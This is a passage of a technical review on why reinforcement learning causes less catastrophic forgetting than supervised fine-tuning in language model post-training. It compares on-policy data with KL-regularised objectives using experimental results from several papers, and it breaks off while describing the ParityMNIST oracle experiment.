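# On-policy data or the KL-regularised objective: what preserves knowledge when language models are post-trained

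## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Post-training is the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, refuses dangerous requests or solves mathematics problems. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training methods into fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers usually run several such stages in a row, and a new stage can damage what an earlier one taught. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s.

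Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a model that became worse at following instructions as it learned new facts. The company, an AI developer, wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. It started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which scored 18% on a quiz about the documents and 85% on IF-eval, a common test of instruction following. Training on the documents alone raised the quiz score to 43% but cut the IF-eval score to 45%. Mixing in ordinary chat helped, though no mixture kept the IF-eval score at 85%. When documents made up 70% of the data, the model scored 36% on the quiz and 79% on IF-eval.

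Several groups have found that reinforcement learning often teaches a new task with less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does, but they disagree about why. Some credit the data, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Others credit the objective, which in some way keeps the model close to its starting point. Still others question the comparisons, because supervised fine-tuning might also cause little forgetting with a better learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training).

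### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts together with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and q for whatever source the answers come from, such as human writers or a stronger model. The loss is

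L(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from q.

An answer adds 0.7 to this loss if the model already gives it a 50% chance, and 2.3 if the model gives it a 10% chance. Training therefore pulls the model towards whatever the source contains, no matter how unlikely the model was to produce it.

In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model writes its own answers, and a program returns a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. REINFORCE, a classical algorithm for learning from such rewards, in its simplest form multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) by the reward, so wrong answers contribute nothing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that this amounts to sampling answers from the model and running SFT on only the correct ones. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning and SFT can therefore use the same formula and differ only in where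 the answers come from.

Most current work replaces the raw reward with an advantage estimate, which measures how much better an answer did than the model's average on that prompt. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm in most of the experiments at issue, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model writes five answers and two are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. The update raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that prompt.

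The textbook version of the objective adds a penalty to the reward:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π0), with y drawn from π.

Here π0 is the model before this round of training. KL measures how far the trained model has moved from π0, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. When β is zero, the objective includes only the reward.

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model under training, at or near the moment of the update. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. The distinction is a matter of degree. GRPO can sample new answers at every step, but Lambert notes that most such algorithms run slightly off-policy because developers often take a few gradient steps on each batch of answers before sampling again. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants that fall between GRPO and ordinary SFT. Self-SFT trains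 on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, so its data become off-policy as soon as the model begins to change. Iterative-SFT samples new correct answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts).

### KL divergence in both directions

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q over possible answers is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log[P(y)/Q(y)].

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) between two distributions over answers is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of P and Q, because it is an average over answers weighted by their probability under P. This dependence on order causes much of the confusion in the literature.

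Forward and reverse KL can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the target gives probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. One model gives each answer a third, while another gives 98% to the first and 1% to each of the others. Forward KL, KL(target‖model), is 0.36 for the even model and 1.59 for the concentrated one, which gives only 1% to an answer that has 49.5% under the target. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), is 0.63 for the concentrated model and 0.91 for the even one, which puts a third of its probability on an answer that has only 1% under the target. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" because it tends to be lower for models that cover everything the target does. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it can be low for a model that settles on one good option.

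SFT minimises forward KL towards the source of its answers, because its loss equals KL(q‖π) plus a constant that training cannot change.

The same two directions also measure drift when the starting model replaces the target. The penalty in J is the reverse direction, KL(π‖π0), which is large when the trained model favours answers to which the starting model gave very low probability. Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift mainly by the forward direction, KL(π0‖π), which is large when the trained model drops answers that the starting model used to give. A model can score low on one and high on the other. If the starting model had the 49.5/49.5/1 distribution and training changed it to 98/1/1, the penalty in J would be 0.63 and Shenfeld and colleagues' measure would be 1.59.

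### Gain and drop

Chen and colleagues score each training run by its gain and its drop. The gain is the increase in the model's accuracy on the new task. The drop is the average decrease in its accuracy on a set of other tasks, so a negative drop means the model improved on them on average. In the Thinking Machines case, the gain was 25 points and the drop was 40 points, measured on a single test of instruction following.

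A drop in earlier abilities is hard to interpret without the gain on the new task, since a model whose weights never change forgets nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train dozens of models with different settings for each method and trace the frontier, the best retention that the method achieves at each level of success on the new task.

### Why GRPO against SFT is not a clean test

Suppose GRPO and SFT reach the same gain and GRPO shows the smaller drop. Chen and colleagues list three differences that could be responsible:

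- the source of the data: GRPO trains on answers from the current model, SFT on answers from elsewhere;
- the KL penalty: GRPO's objective usually includes one towards the starting model, and SFT's does not;
- the weighting: GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, which can be negative, while SFT treats every answer in the data as equally worth imitating.

On-policy data, negative examples and an explicit KL penalty can each be present or absent independently of the others, which makes eight possible training methods. A plain comparison covers only two methods that differ in all three respects, so any of the three, alone or in combination, could produce the gap in retained knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues discuss only the source of the data and the negative examples, because they ran GRPO without an explicit KL penalty.

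The list is probably incomplete. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, add that such comparisons also change the density of supervision and the optimisation procedure. SFT has a target for every token (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas a checkable reward gives one score for a whole answer. GRPO's reward also gives no signal on prompts where every answer earned the same reward, while SFT gets a signal from every example, so using the same learning rate for both does not ensure that the two models change by the same amount.

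### Three meanings of "KL-regularised objective"

Much of the disagreement shrinks once it is clear which of three things an author means by KL regularisation.

The narrowest meaning is the explicit penalty, the β term in J. Chen and colleagues tested its effect by running GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says such penalties are widely used against forgetting but warns that they can also hold back learning of the new task. According to Lambert, they remain standard in training on human preferences, but many developers of reasoning models have turned them off. Developers who use the penalty must also choose which prompts to compute it on, and they usually choose those of the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of models that handle images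 as well as text, argues that the loss of old abilities is limited by the divergence on the old tasks, which a penalty on new-task prompts does not directly control.

The phrase can also mean that the loss as a whole amounts to reverse KL towards some target. The reward objective with β above zero is one such loss, and its target is the starting model reweighted towards rewarded answers. In other cases the target is a different model. In Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model grades every token by reverse KL. If the teacher is a stronger model that behaves differently, this loss draws the student away from its starting point. Piskorz and colleagues vary the direction of the KL separately from the source of the data, but in their experiments KL always compares student with teacher, so their results on "KL direction" are not about a penalty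 for leaving the starting model.

In the loosest sense, the model simply ends training close to where it began, whether or not the loss included a term to keep it there. Shenfeld and colleagues have this sense in mind. They claim that on-policy training is biased towards solutions near the starting model even without a penalty, and that this closeness explains why the model forgets less.

Two conclusions that seem to contradict each other can therefore both be true. Chen and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation, meaning the explicit penalty, does not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that KL divergence from the starting model governs forgetting, and by this they mean the divergence that results from training. Both papers name on-policy data as the cause of the reduced forgetting. They disagree on a separate question, how well closeness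 to the starting model predicts forgetting. Few authors, if any, hold that the explicit penalty alone preserves knowledge, so a dispute between "on-policy data" and "the KL penalty" would have almost no one on the penalty's side.

### The question as a two-by-two design

A fairer comparison would vary whether the data are on-policy separately from whether the objective has an anchor. An anchor is any term or target in the loss that ties the model to the starting model or to a recent copy, whatever the source of the data. The explicit penalty is an anchor. Reverse KL towards a target is an anchor only if the target is built from the starting model or a recent copy. How close the trained model stays to the starting model is an outcome to measure at the end, not one of the two variables.

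| | No anchor | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy data | GRPO with β = 0 | GRPO with β above 0 |
| Off-policy data | SFT on a stronger model's answers | The same SFT plus a KL term towards the starting model |

If the source of the data is what matters, the top row should show smaller drops than the bottom row in both columns, at equal gain. If the anchor matters, the right column should show smaller drops than the left in both rows. The effects may also interact. An anchor might help a lot with off-policy data but hardly at all with on-policy data, because a model that trains on its own answers already stays close to where it started. Comparing GRPO with and without its penalty would then show no difference, and someone might conclude that anchors are useless even though the test covered only the top row. Chen and colleagues' experiment with β is such a test, so it bears on why GRPO causes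 little forgetting but leaves open whether an anchor could reduce forgetting in SFT.

The table does not include the learning rate, which must be swept separately for each cell. Piskorz and colleagues find that it affects forgetting far more than the source of the data does. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also identifies it as a main factor in the trade-off between learning and retention, both for SFT and for an on-policy method. If these findings hold in general, most of the difference between the cells should disappear once each is well tuned.

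The axes are also less separate than they look in the table, because training data can anchor a model to an earlier checkpoint. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model answers prompts from earlier tasks before each new stage, and the best-scoring answers go into the next round of ordinary SFT. The loss has no penalty term, but on average the gradient on those answers pulls the model back towards the checkpoint that wrote them. Thinking Machines used the same effect in its document training by mixing in chat data made up of Qwen3-8B's own answers, which the company describes as a forward-KL regulariser. Such methods belong in the right-hand column even though their loss is plain SFT.

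Which combination of data and objective preserves knowledge matters partly because on-policy training is expensive. It has to generate new answers for as long as it runs, while a fixed dataset can be reused. Piskorz and colleagues observe that the extra expense may often be unnecessary if the benefits come from other design choices, and Chen and colleagues tested sampling once per epoch for the same reason. The expense also depends on the training method. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who spent 17,920 GPU hours on reinforcement learning and 1,800 on on-policy distillation, and the distilled model scored higher on a mathematics benchmark. Both methods train on the model's own samples, but distillation provides feedback on every token. An explicit penalty also adds memory and computation, since the developer must keep a copy of the starting model in memory and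 run it on each answer.

The other reason is safety training, which is an earlier stage that later stages can erase. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that the open models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became more likely to give harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless data such as school mathematics, and treats this as a case of catastrophic forgetting. Very little data can cause it. In one condition of *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmful requests succeeded 83% of the time after fine-tuning on only 100 randomly chosen benign examples, and still 54% of the time when the examples were picked to avoid strongly conflicting gradients. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets when they average the drop across tasks.

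For a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, which protections are practical depends on the answer. Most customers bring fixed datasets, so they fall in the bottom row. If an anchor or a lower learning rate preserves refusals there, the company can build it into the service. If only on-policy data works, the company would have to replace the customers' examples with answers its own model generates.

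## The case for on-policy data

Chen and colleagues (October 2025, published at ICML 2026) argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because the model trains on answers it has just written. They also argue that neither the KL penalty nor the advantage estimate accounts for this protection. If they are right, developers could get much of the protection from ordinary SFT, provided they keep replacing the training answers with new ones from the model.

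### GRPO against two kinds of SFT

The experiments used four chat models: Meta's Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. Chen and colleagues trained each model on one of three tasks. IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and Countdown requires an equation that combines a short list of numbers to reach a target. After training on one task, they tested the model on the other two, the MATH benchmark and two safety datasets, so every drop is an average over these five tasks.

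Chen and colleagues compared three methods, training with each for two epochs on 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. SFT used answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. Self-SFT used five answers per prompt from the starting model. They removed wrong answers from both SFT datasets. GRPO also used five answers per prompt, but sampled them throughout training and updated the model immediately after each batch, so its data were fully on-policy.

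The table gives their results for the two larger models in percentage points, with the gain before the slash and the drop after it. REINFORCE, unlike GRPO, has no advantage estimate.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
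| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The most striking result came from training Llama 8B on MMLU. SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and slightly improved performance on the other tasks. When trained on Countdown, both models also learned more and forgot less with GRPO than with SFT, so GRPO's small drops on other tasks cannot be explained by less learning. The IFEval results are harder to interpret because SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO with either model, and some of its extra forgetting may be due to that larger gain.

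The gap also appeared in ordinary conversation. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's replies beat GPT-4's. Llama 8B started with a win rate of 41.6% and stayed between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO, whichever task it had trained on. Its win rate fell to 23.5% after SFT on IFEval, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. Qwen 7B's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown.

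Win rates near zero probably have more to do with format than with lost knowledge. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that the SFT answers Chen and colleagues released for Countdown contain no reasoning, although the prompt tells the model to think first. SFT on Countdown may have taught the model to reply immediately with an equation, which would hurt it in mathematics and chat regardless of what it still knew, whereas under GRPO it could keep reasoning. The MMLU and IFEval results are better evidence of forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* re-ran both with the Llama models and reproduced the pattern at the learning rates in Chen and colleagues' released script, but SFT caused far less forgetting under other settings.

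### Why a mode-seeking objective could forget less

These results seem to conflict with the usual account of KL divergence, which implies that training on the mode-seeking reward objective should make a model lose more of its old behaviour than mode-covering SFT does. Chen and colleagues built a toy model to find out why.

In the toy model, every answer is a point on a line. Old abilities form a bell curve centred at −3 and the new task forms a narrower one centred at 3.5. An ideal model would put 75% of its probability on the old curve and 25% on the new one. The gain is how much more of the new curve the model covers after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the drop is how much less of the old curve it covers. Chen and colleagues trained until the gain reached 0.9 and then compared the drops.

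The model was first a single bell curve, starting at −3.2. It could learn the new task only by moving or stretching away from the old one, so it forgot a great deal under either loss. The drop was 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, as the usual account predicts.

Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old abilities and one at 0.5, partway towards the new task. This setup is meant to resemble a real language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour, some of them close to what it is about to learn. Forward KL now reduced the old coverage by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and barely changed the first. At a lower learning rate, forward KL preserved the old curve too, but failed to learn the new task. They tried only two learning rates for forward KL, 0.15 and 0.01, so a setting in between might have done better.

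The second curve started 3 units from the new task. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to 4, 5 and 6 units, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics of this two-curve model. Let w be the probability that the model puts on old behaviour, and suppose that old and new behaviour do not overlap at all. If training uses data from the new task only, the forward KL is

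−log(1 − w) + (how badly the model fits the new task).

The first term is 1.39 at w = 0.75, 0.29 at w = 0.25 and zero at w = 0. The loss therefore keeps falling as the model gives up its old behaviour, even if it reproduces that behaviour perfectly, because probability spent on old behaviour never helps to predict new-task data. For reverse KL towards a target that is 75% old behaviour, the corresponding term is

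w·log(w/0.75) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/0.25).

This is zero at w = 0.75 and rises to 1.39 at w = 0, so the loss itself preserves the old behaviour.

The formulas also show why the toy model is weak evidence about data. Forward KL was fitted only to the new task, whereas the target for reverse KL already contained the old behaviour in the right proportion, so only reverse KL had an anchor in the sense of the two-by-two table. Chen and colleagues' main text describes both losses as minimised towards the new curve, but their appendix gives the target as a mixture of both curves, and reverse KL towards the new curve alone would penalise any probability left on the old one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that forward KL retains old behaviour once the data include some of it. If a fraction λ of the samples are old, the best w is exactly λ. The forward KL data in the toy model contained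 no old behaviour, and sampling from the model is only one way to supply it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the role of on-policy data has not yet been established theoretically.

There is a better argument for the data, and it needs no target at all. Suppose a model writes many answers to a prompt and then trains on all of them, right or wrong. The average gradient of log π is zero:

Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

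A model already fits its own output as well as it can, so training it on only its correct answers pushes it to change only in the ways those answers differ from its wrong ones. Training on another model's answers pushes it to change in every way the two models differ, including tone, layout and phrasing that have nothing to do with correctness.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces this push to particular tokens. The paper compared ordinary SFT data with the model's own output and found a cluster of tokens in the SFT data to which the model gave very low probability while giving high probability to another token. It calls these tokens "confident conflicts", and they were largely absent from the model's own output. If the model gives 98% to one token and 1% to the token in the data, the gradient pushes the first down and the second up about as hard as it can. The model samples the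 1% token only once in a hundred times on average, so such updates are rare when it trains on its own output.

Forgetting nearly disappeared on that paper's benchmarks when training ignored the loss on tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of how undecided the model is). This supports the idea that a mismatch between the data and the model causes forgetting. It also suggests that sampling from the model may not be necessary, since the data were still off-policy and only the worst-fitting tokens were excluded from the loss.

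### How fresh the answers must be

If training on a model's own answers does little harm because the model already fits them, it should do more harm as the model moves away from the version that wrote them. Self-SFT tests this because its answers come from the starting model and never change. The table gives the drops for the two smaller models.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
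| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT, which trains a model only on its own answers, caused less forgetting than SFT on IFEval. On MMLU it caused more, with both models. Chen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the starting model is not enough to prevent forgetting.

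Drops this large are hard to explain by staleness alone. The starting model wrote the correct answers itself, so training on them should produce a model close to it. Something else, such as the learning rate or the second pass over the same answers, may also contribute to the drops. Later experiments give conflicting results on how much forgetting Self-SFT causes.

Chen and colleagues ran Iterative-SFT, which trains on new answers every epoch, on IFEval and MMLU with the two Qwen models, adding rounds until its accuracy on the new task matched that of SFT. The models showed mild forgetting or none. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the loss is plain SFT, with no KL penalty, advantage estimate or negative examples. Accuracy on the new task is at least as high as SFT's, so the models didn't forget less because they learned less, and the extra rounds gave them more opportunity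 to forget.

Iterative-SFT is also far from strictly on-policy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that strict on-policy training requires new data after every gradient step. Iterative-SFT keeps the same data for an epoch, which in these experiments probably covers dozens of steps or more. If answers that old still preserve the model's knowledge, developers can generate them in large batches, which is much more efficient than stopping to sample at each step.

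The comparison between Iterative-SFT and Self-SFT still has a confound. As a model improves, it begins to solve prompts it used to fail, so each new round of Iterative-SFT adds correct answers to harder prompts as well as newer answers to the easy ones. Self-SFT never trains on those harder prompts. A cleaner test would hold the set of prompts fixed and vary only the age of the answers. It would also help to test Iterative-SFT on Llama, the model on which Self-SFT and SFT caused the most forgetting.

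Chen and colleagues tried another halfway method, SFT on answers that a model had written during a GRPO run. The gains were marginally smaller than those of GRPO and the drops only slightly larger. The answers came from successive versions of the model as it trained, so they could be close to on-policy for a new SFT run that improved at about the same pace. But the result also fits a looser explanation, that answers are safe as long as they resemble what the starting model would write, whether or not the current model wrote them. Chen and colleagues describe the benefit of such data as "yet-to-be-identified".

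### REINFORCE and the advantage estimate

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, explain the gap differently. They trained a Qwen model that handles images and text on seven question-answering datasets in turn, and measured how far its accuracy on each had fallen from its peak by the end. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points with SFT, 2.3 with GRPO, 2.1 with RLOO and 3.8 with ReMax. RLOO and ReMax estimate the advantage differently from GRPO.

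In their account, the advantage term in GRPO protects existing knowledge because it is zero when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so the model isn't updated. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time, even when the question is far beyond its ability, and these updates disturb the model's existing knowledge.

Chen and colleagues reply with the REINFORCE comparison. With a reward of 1 or 0, REINFORCE learns only from correct answers, so it is roughly Self-SFT with new answers sampled at every step. If REINFORCE forgets little, then low forgetting does not require the advantage estimate.

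On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE forgot as little as GRPO. Chen and colleagues infer that GRPO's advantage estimate mainly affects how much the model learns, while on-policy data account for how little it forgets. But REINFORCE often learned much less, which gave it less opportunity to forget. With Llama 8B on Countdown, for example, it gained 7.5 points, while GRPO gained 60.4.

REINFORCE and GRPO had the most similar gains with Llama 8B on IFEval, 17.8 and 18.4 points, but REINFORCE's drop was more than twice as large (7.7 against 3.4). With Qwen 7B on the same task, REINFORCE gained a third as much as GRPO and still had the larger drop (2.9 against 0.2). It also lost more per point gained than SFT, whose drop was 5.6 for a gain of 24.2. So the advantage estimate may well help with retention, at least on IFEval.

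Comparing REINFORCE with SFT gives stronger evidence for on-policy data than comparing it with GRPO. With Llama 8B on MMLU, REINFORCE gained 8.6 points with no loss on other tasks, while SFT gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 on other tasks. The 2.5-point difference in gain is unlikely to explain such a large difference in loss. On-policy training can evidently preserve much of a model's prior performance without an advantage estimate, even if the estimate sometimes helps preserve more.

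It is also unclear how much of Lai and colleagues' mechanism REINFORCE removes. Subtracting an average from the reward makes the gradient less noisy but, by the identity above, doesn't change the direction of the average update on a prompt. Like GRPO, REINFORCE makes no update when every answer to a prompt is wrong. Self-SFT is arguably a better test of their account, since it too skips every prompt that the model never solved, yet it caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' runs. One of Lai and colleagues' own results also fits their account poorly. When they removed such prompts before GRPO began, the average fall grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although those prompts were supposed to be a source of harmful noise.

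The advantage estimate matters for learning in any case, which affects how well Iterative-SFT can serve as a lower-compute substitute. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, using Qwen3-4B-Base, synthetic counting problems and no KL penalty. GRPO reached 77.8% on the test problems. Fine-tuning on answers sampled once from the starting model reached 66.9%, about where the model had started, even after a 27-run search for good settings. Three rounds with fresh answers reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. Chaudhry did not measure forgetting. But if methods must match GRPO's gain before their forgetting can be compared, training on fresh correct answers alone may sometimes not reach that gain, as happened with REINFORCE on Countdown.

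### What the position predicts

If Chen and colleagues are right, training a model on its own current answers should cause less forgetting than training it on another model's answers, even when each method's learning rate is tuned separately and both reach the same gain. Changes to the loss should also matter little once the data are on-policy. Their test of the KL penalty fits this second prediction, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

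Retention should also improve as the answers get fresher, with the prompts and the amount of training held fixed. The improvement need not be smooth, since the Iterative-SFT results suggest that generating one new set of answers per epoch gives most of the benefit and that sampling at every step adds less.

Two training runs that change a model equally should be able to cause different amounts of forgetting, depending on where their data came from. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT run and an on-policy distillation run changed the model's output distribution by almost exactly the same amount, but the retention ratio was 0.83 for SFT and 0.95 for distillation. The paper concludes that the source of the training data matters. The experiment was small, though, and SFT and distillation differ in their loss as well as their data.

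When developers use replay, which mixes old tasks into new training, they usually include reference answers that the model did not write. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes forgetting to the data rather than the loss, so replaying the model's own answers to the old prompts should preserve its knowledge better. Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to agents that keep learning after deployment, whose own experience should be safer to learn from than text from the internet or the experience of other agents.

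The protection should weaken when the new task is far from anything the model already does. In that case, the toy model trained with reverse KL started to forget. A language model might instead fail to learn, because it would almost never write an answer that earned a reward. On-policy data would therefore be least available for the tasks where developers most need answers from another source and are most tempted to use SFT.

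The strongest evidence against this position would be a fixed dataset from another model that teaches the new task as well as reinforcement learning does, without a larger loss of existing knowledge.

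## The case for closeness to the starting model

In *RL's Razor* (September 2025; ICLR 2026), Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy data matter because sampling from the current model leads training to a solution near the starting model, and this nearness protects old abilities. If so, any other data that lead to an equally near solution should protect them just as well. Shenfeld and colleagues came close to building such a dataset, though only for a toy problem with ten possible answers. A small network trained on their fixed labels learned the new task and kept more of its old ability than the same network did under reinforcement learning.

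Lambert presents this account as complementary to Chen and colleagues'. The two accounts match for GRPO and for SFT on a stronger model's answers, but they differ for fixed datasets. In Chen and colleagues' account, a fixed dataset loses its value as the model moves away from whatever wrote it, whereas in Shenfeld and colleagues' account, the age of the answers doesn't matter if the behaviour they teach is close to the starting model's.

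The argument depends on two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that on-policy training ends at a small KL divergence from the starting model, and that a small KL divergence means little forgetting.

### Retention at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chat model, on mathematics questions, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. They used GRPO for the language model and REINFORCE with normalised rewards for the robot model. In both cases they rewarded only success and used no KL penalty.

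For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 supplied the mathematics answers and GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers. The robot model imitated successful runs by RT-1, another robot model. To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the language model on six benchmarks unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

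*RL's Razor* uses frontiers to compare retention at the same accuracy on the new task, which was not possible with Chen and colleagues' IFEval results. Each method's curve follows the runs within two accuracy points of the best trade-off. The published grid has 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so the search for a good trade-off, if anything, favoured SFT.

With GRPO, scores on old benchmarks stayed almost flat as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, they fell whichever new task the model learned. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with a sharp drop in old scores. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old ability at moderate accuracy, then lost it quickly as they approached their best scores on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion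 parameters, the models started from higher scores but still lost old ability as they learned.

These results are good evidence that GRPO forgets less than SFT on those datasets, but weaker evidence about SFT in general. The lowest learning rate in the SFT sweep for the language model was 1e-5, and a lower one might have produced a better curve. Each task also had only one source of SFT answers. DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning probably look very unlike the output of a small chat model, which may be why the results were worst for mathematics. The closeness account would predict that, but the frontiers alone can't confirm it.

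### Four methods on the chemistry task

To separate the effect of on-policy data from that of negative examples, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | The model's own current answers | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers pushed down | GRPO | SimPO |
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce is the simplest form of REINFORCE, with no advantage estimate. SimPO trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Here the better answers came from the SFT dataset, and an external model supplied the wrong ones.

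1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached the same accuracy as the other two at a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, not negative examples, account for the difference. Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results agree, but Shenfeld's comparison is cleaner because REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO in Chen's runs.

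SimPO is an imperfect stand-in for "GRPO with off-policy data" because it has a different loss. Shenfeld and colleagues chose it because only lowering the probability of wrong answers made training unstable. The test also never trains the model on correct answers from its own starting version. The off-policy data in the right-hand column come from a different model, so the experiment can't show whether staleness or unfamiliarity causes the damage. Separating the two requires knowing which solution lies closest to the starting model.

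### The closest solution is the filtered starting model

Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20 respectively. Only A and B are correct, so the model is right 40% of the time, and training should raise that to 100%. Many policies would achieve this, because the model could always answer A, always answer B, or mix the two in any proportion.

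Lemma 5.1 in *RL's Razor* identifies the closest. Let S be the set of correct answers and π0(S) their total probability under the starting model. A policy π that is always correct puts all its probability on S. For any answer y in S, π0(y) equals π0(S) times π0(y|S), the probability of y once the wrong answers have been thrown away. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π0(·|S)) − log π0(S).

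The last term does not depend on π. The other term is zero when π equals π0(·|S) and positive otherwise, so the closest solution is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. Rejection sampling produces samples from this solution by drawing answers from the starting model and keeping the correct ones.

In the example, filtering gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25.

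| Policy | A | B | KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered starting model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Even mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

All four policies get the maximum score. A teacher that always answers B would still move the model two and a half times as far from its starting point as filtering does, because the model seldom answered B before training.

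### The oracle experiment

Nobody can write down a language model's filtered distribution over all possible answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues made a task small enough for this to be possible. ParityMNIST uses images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, but counts any digit of the right parity as correct. For a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

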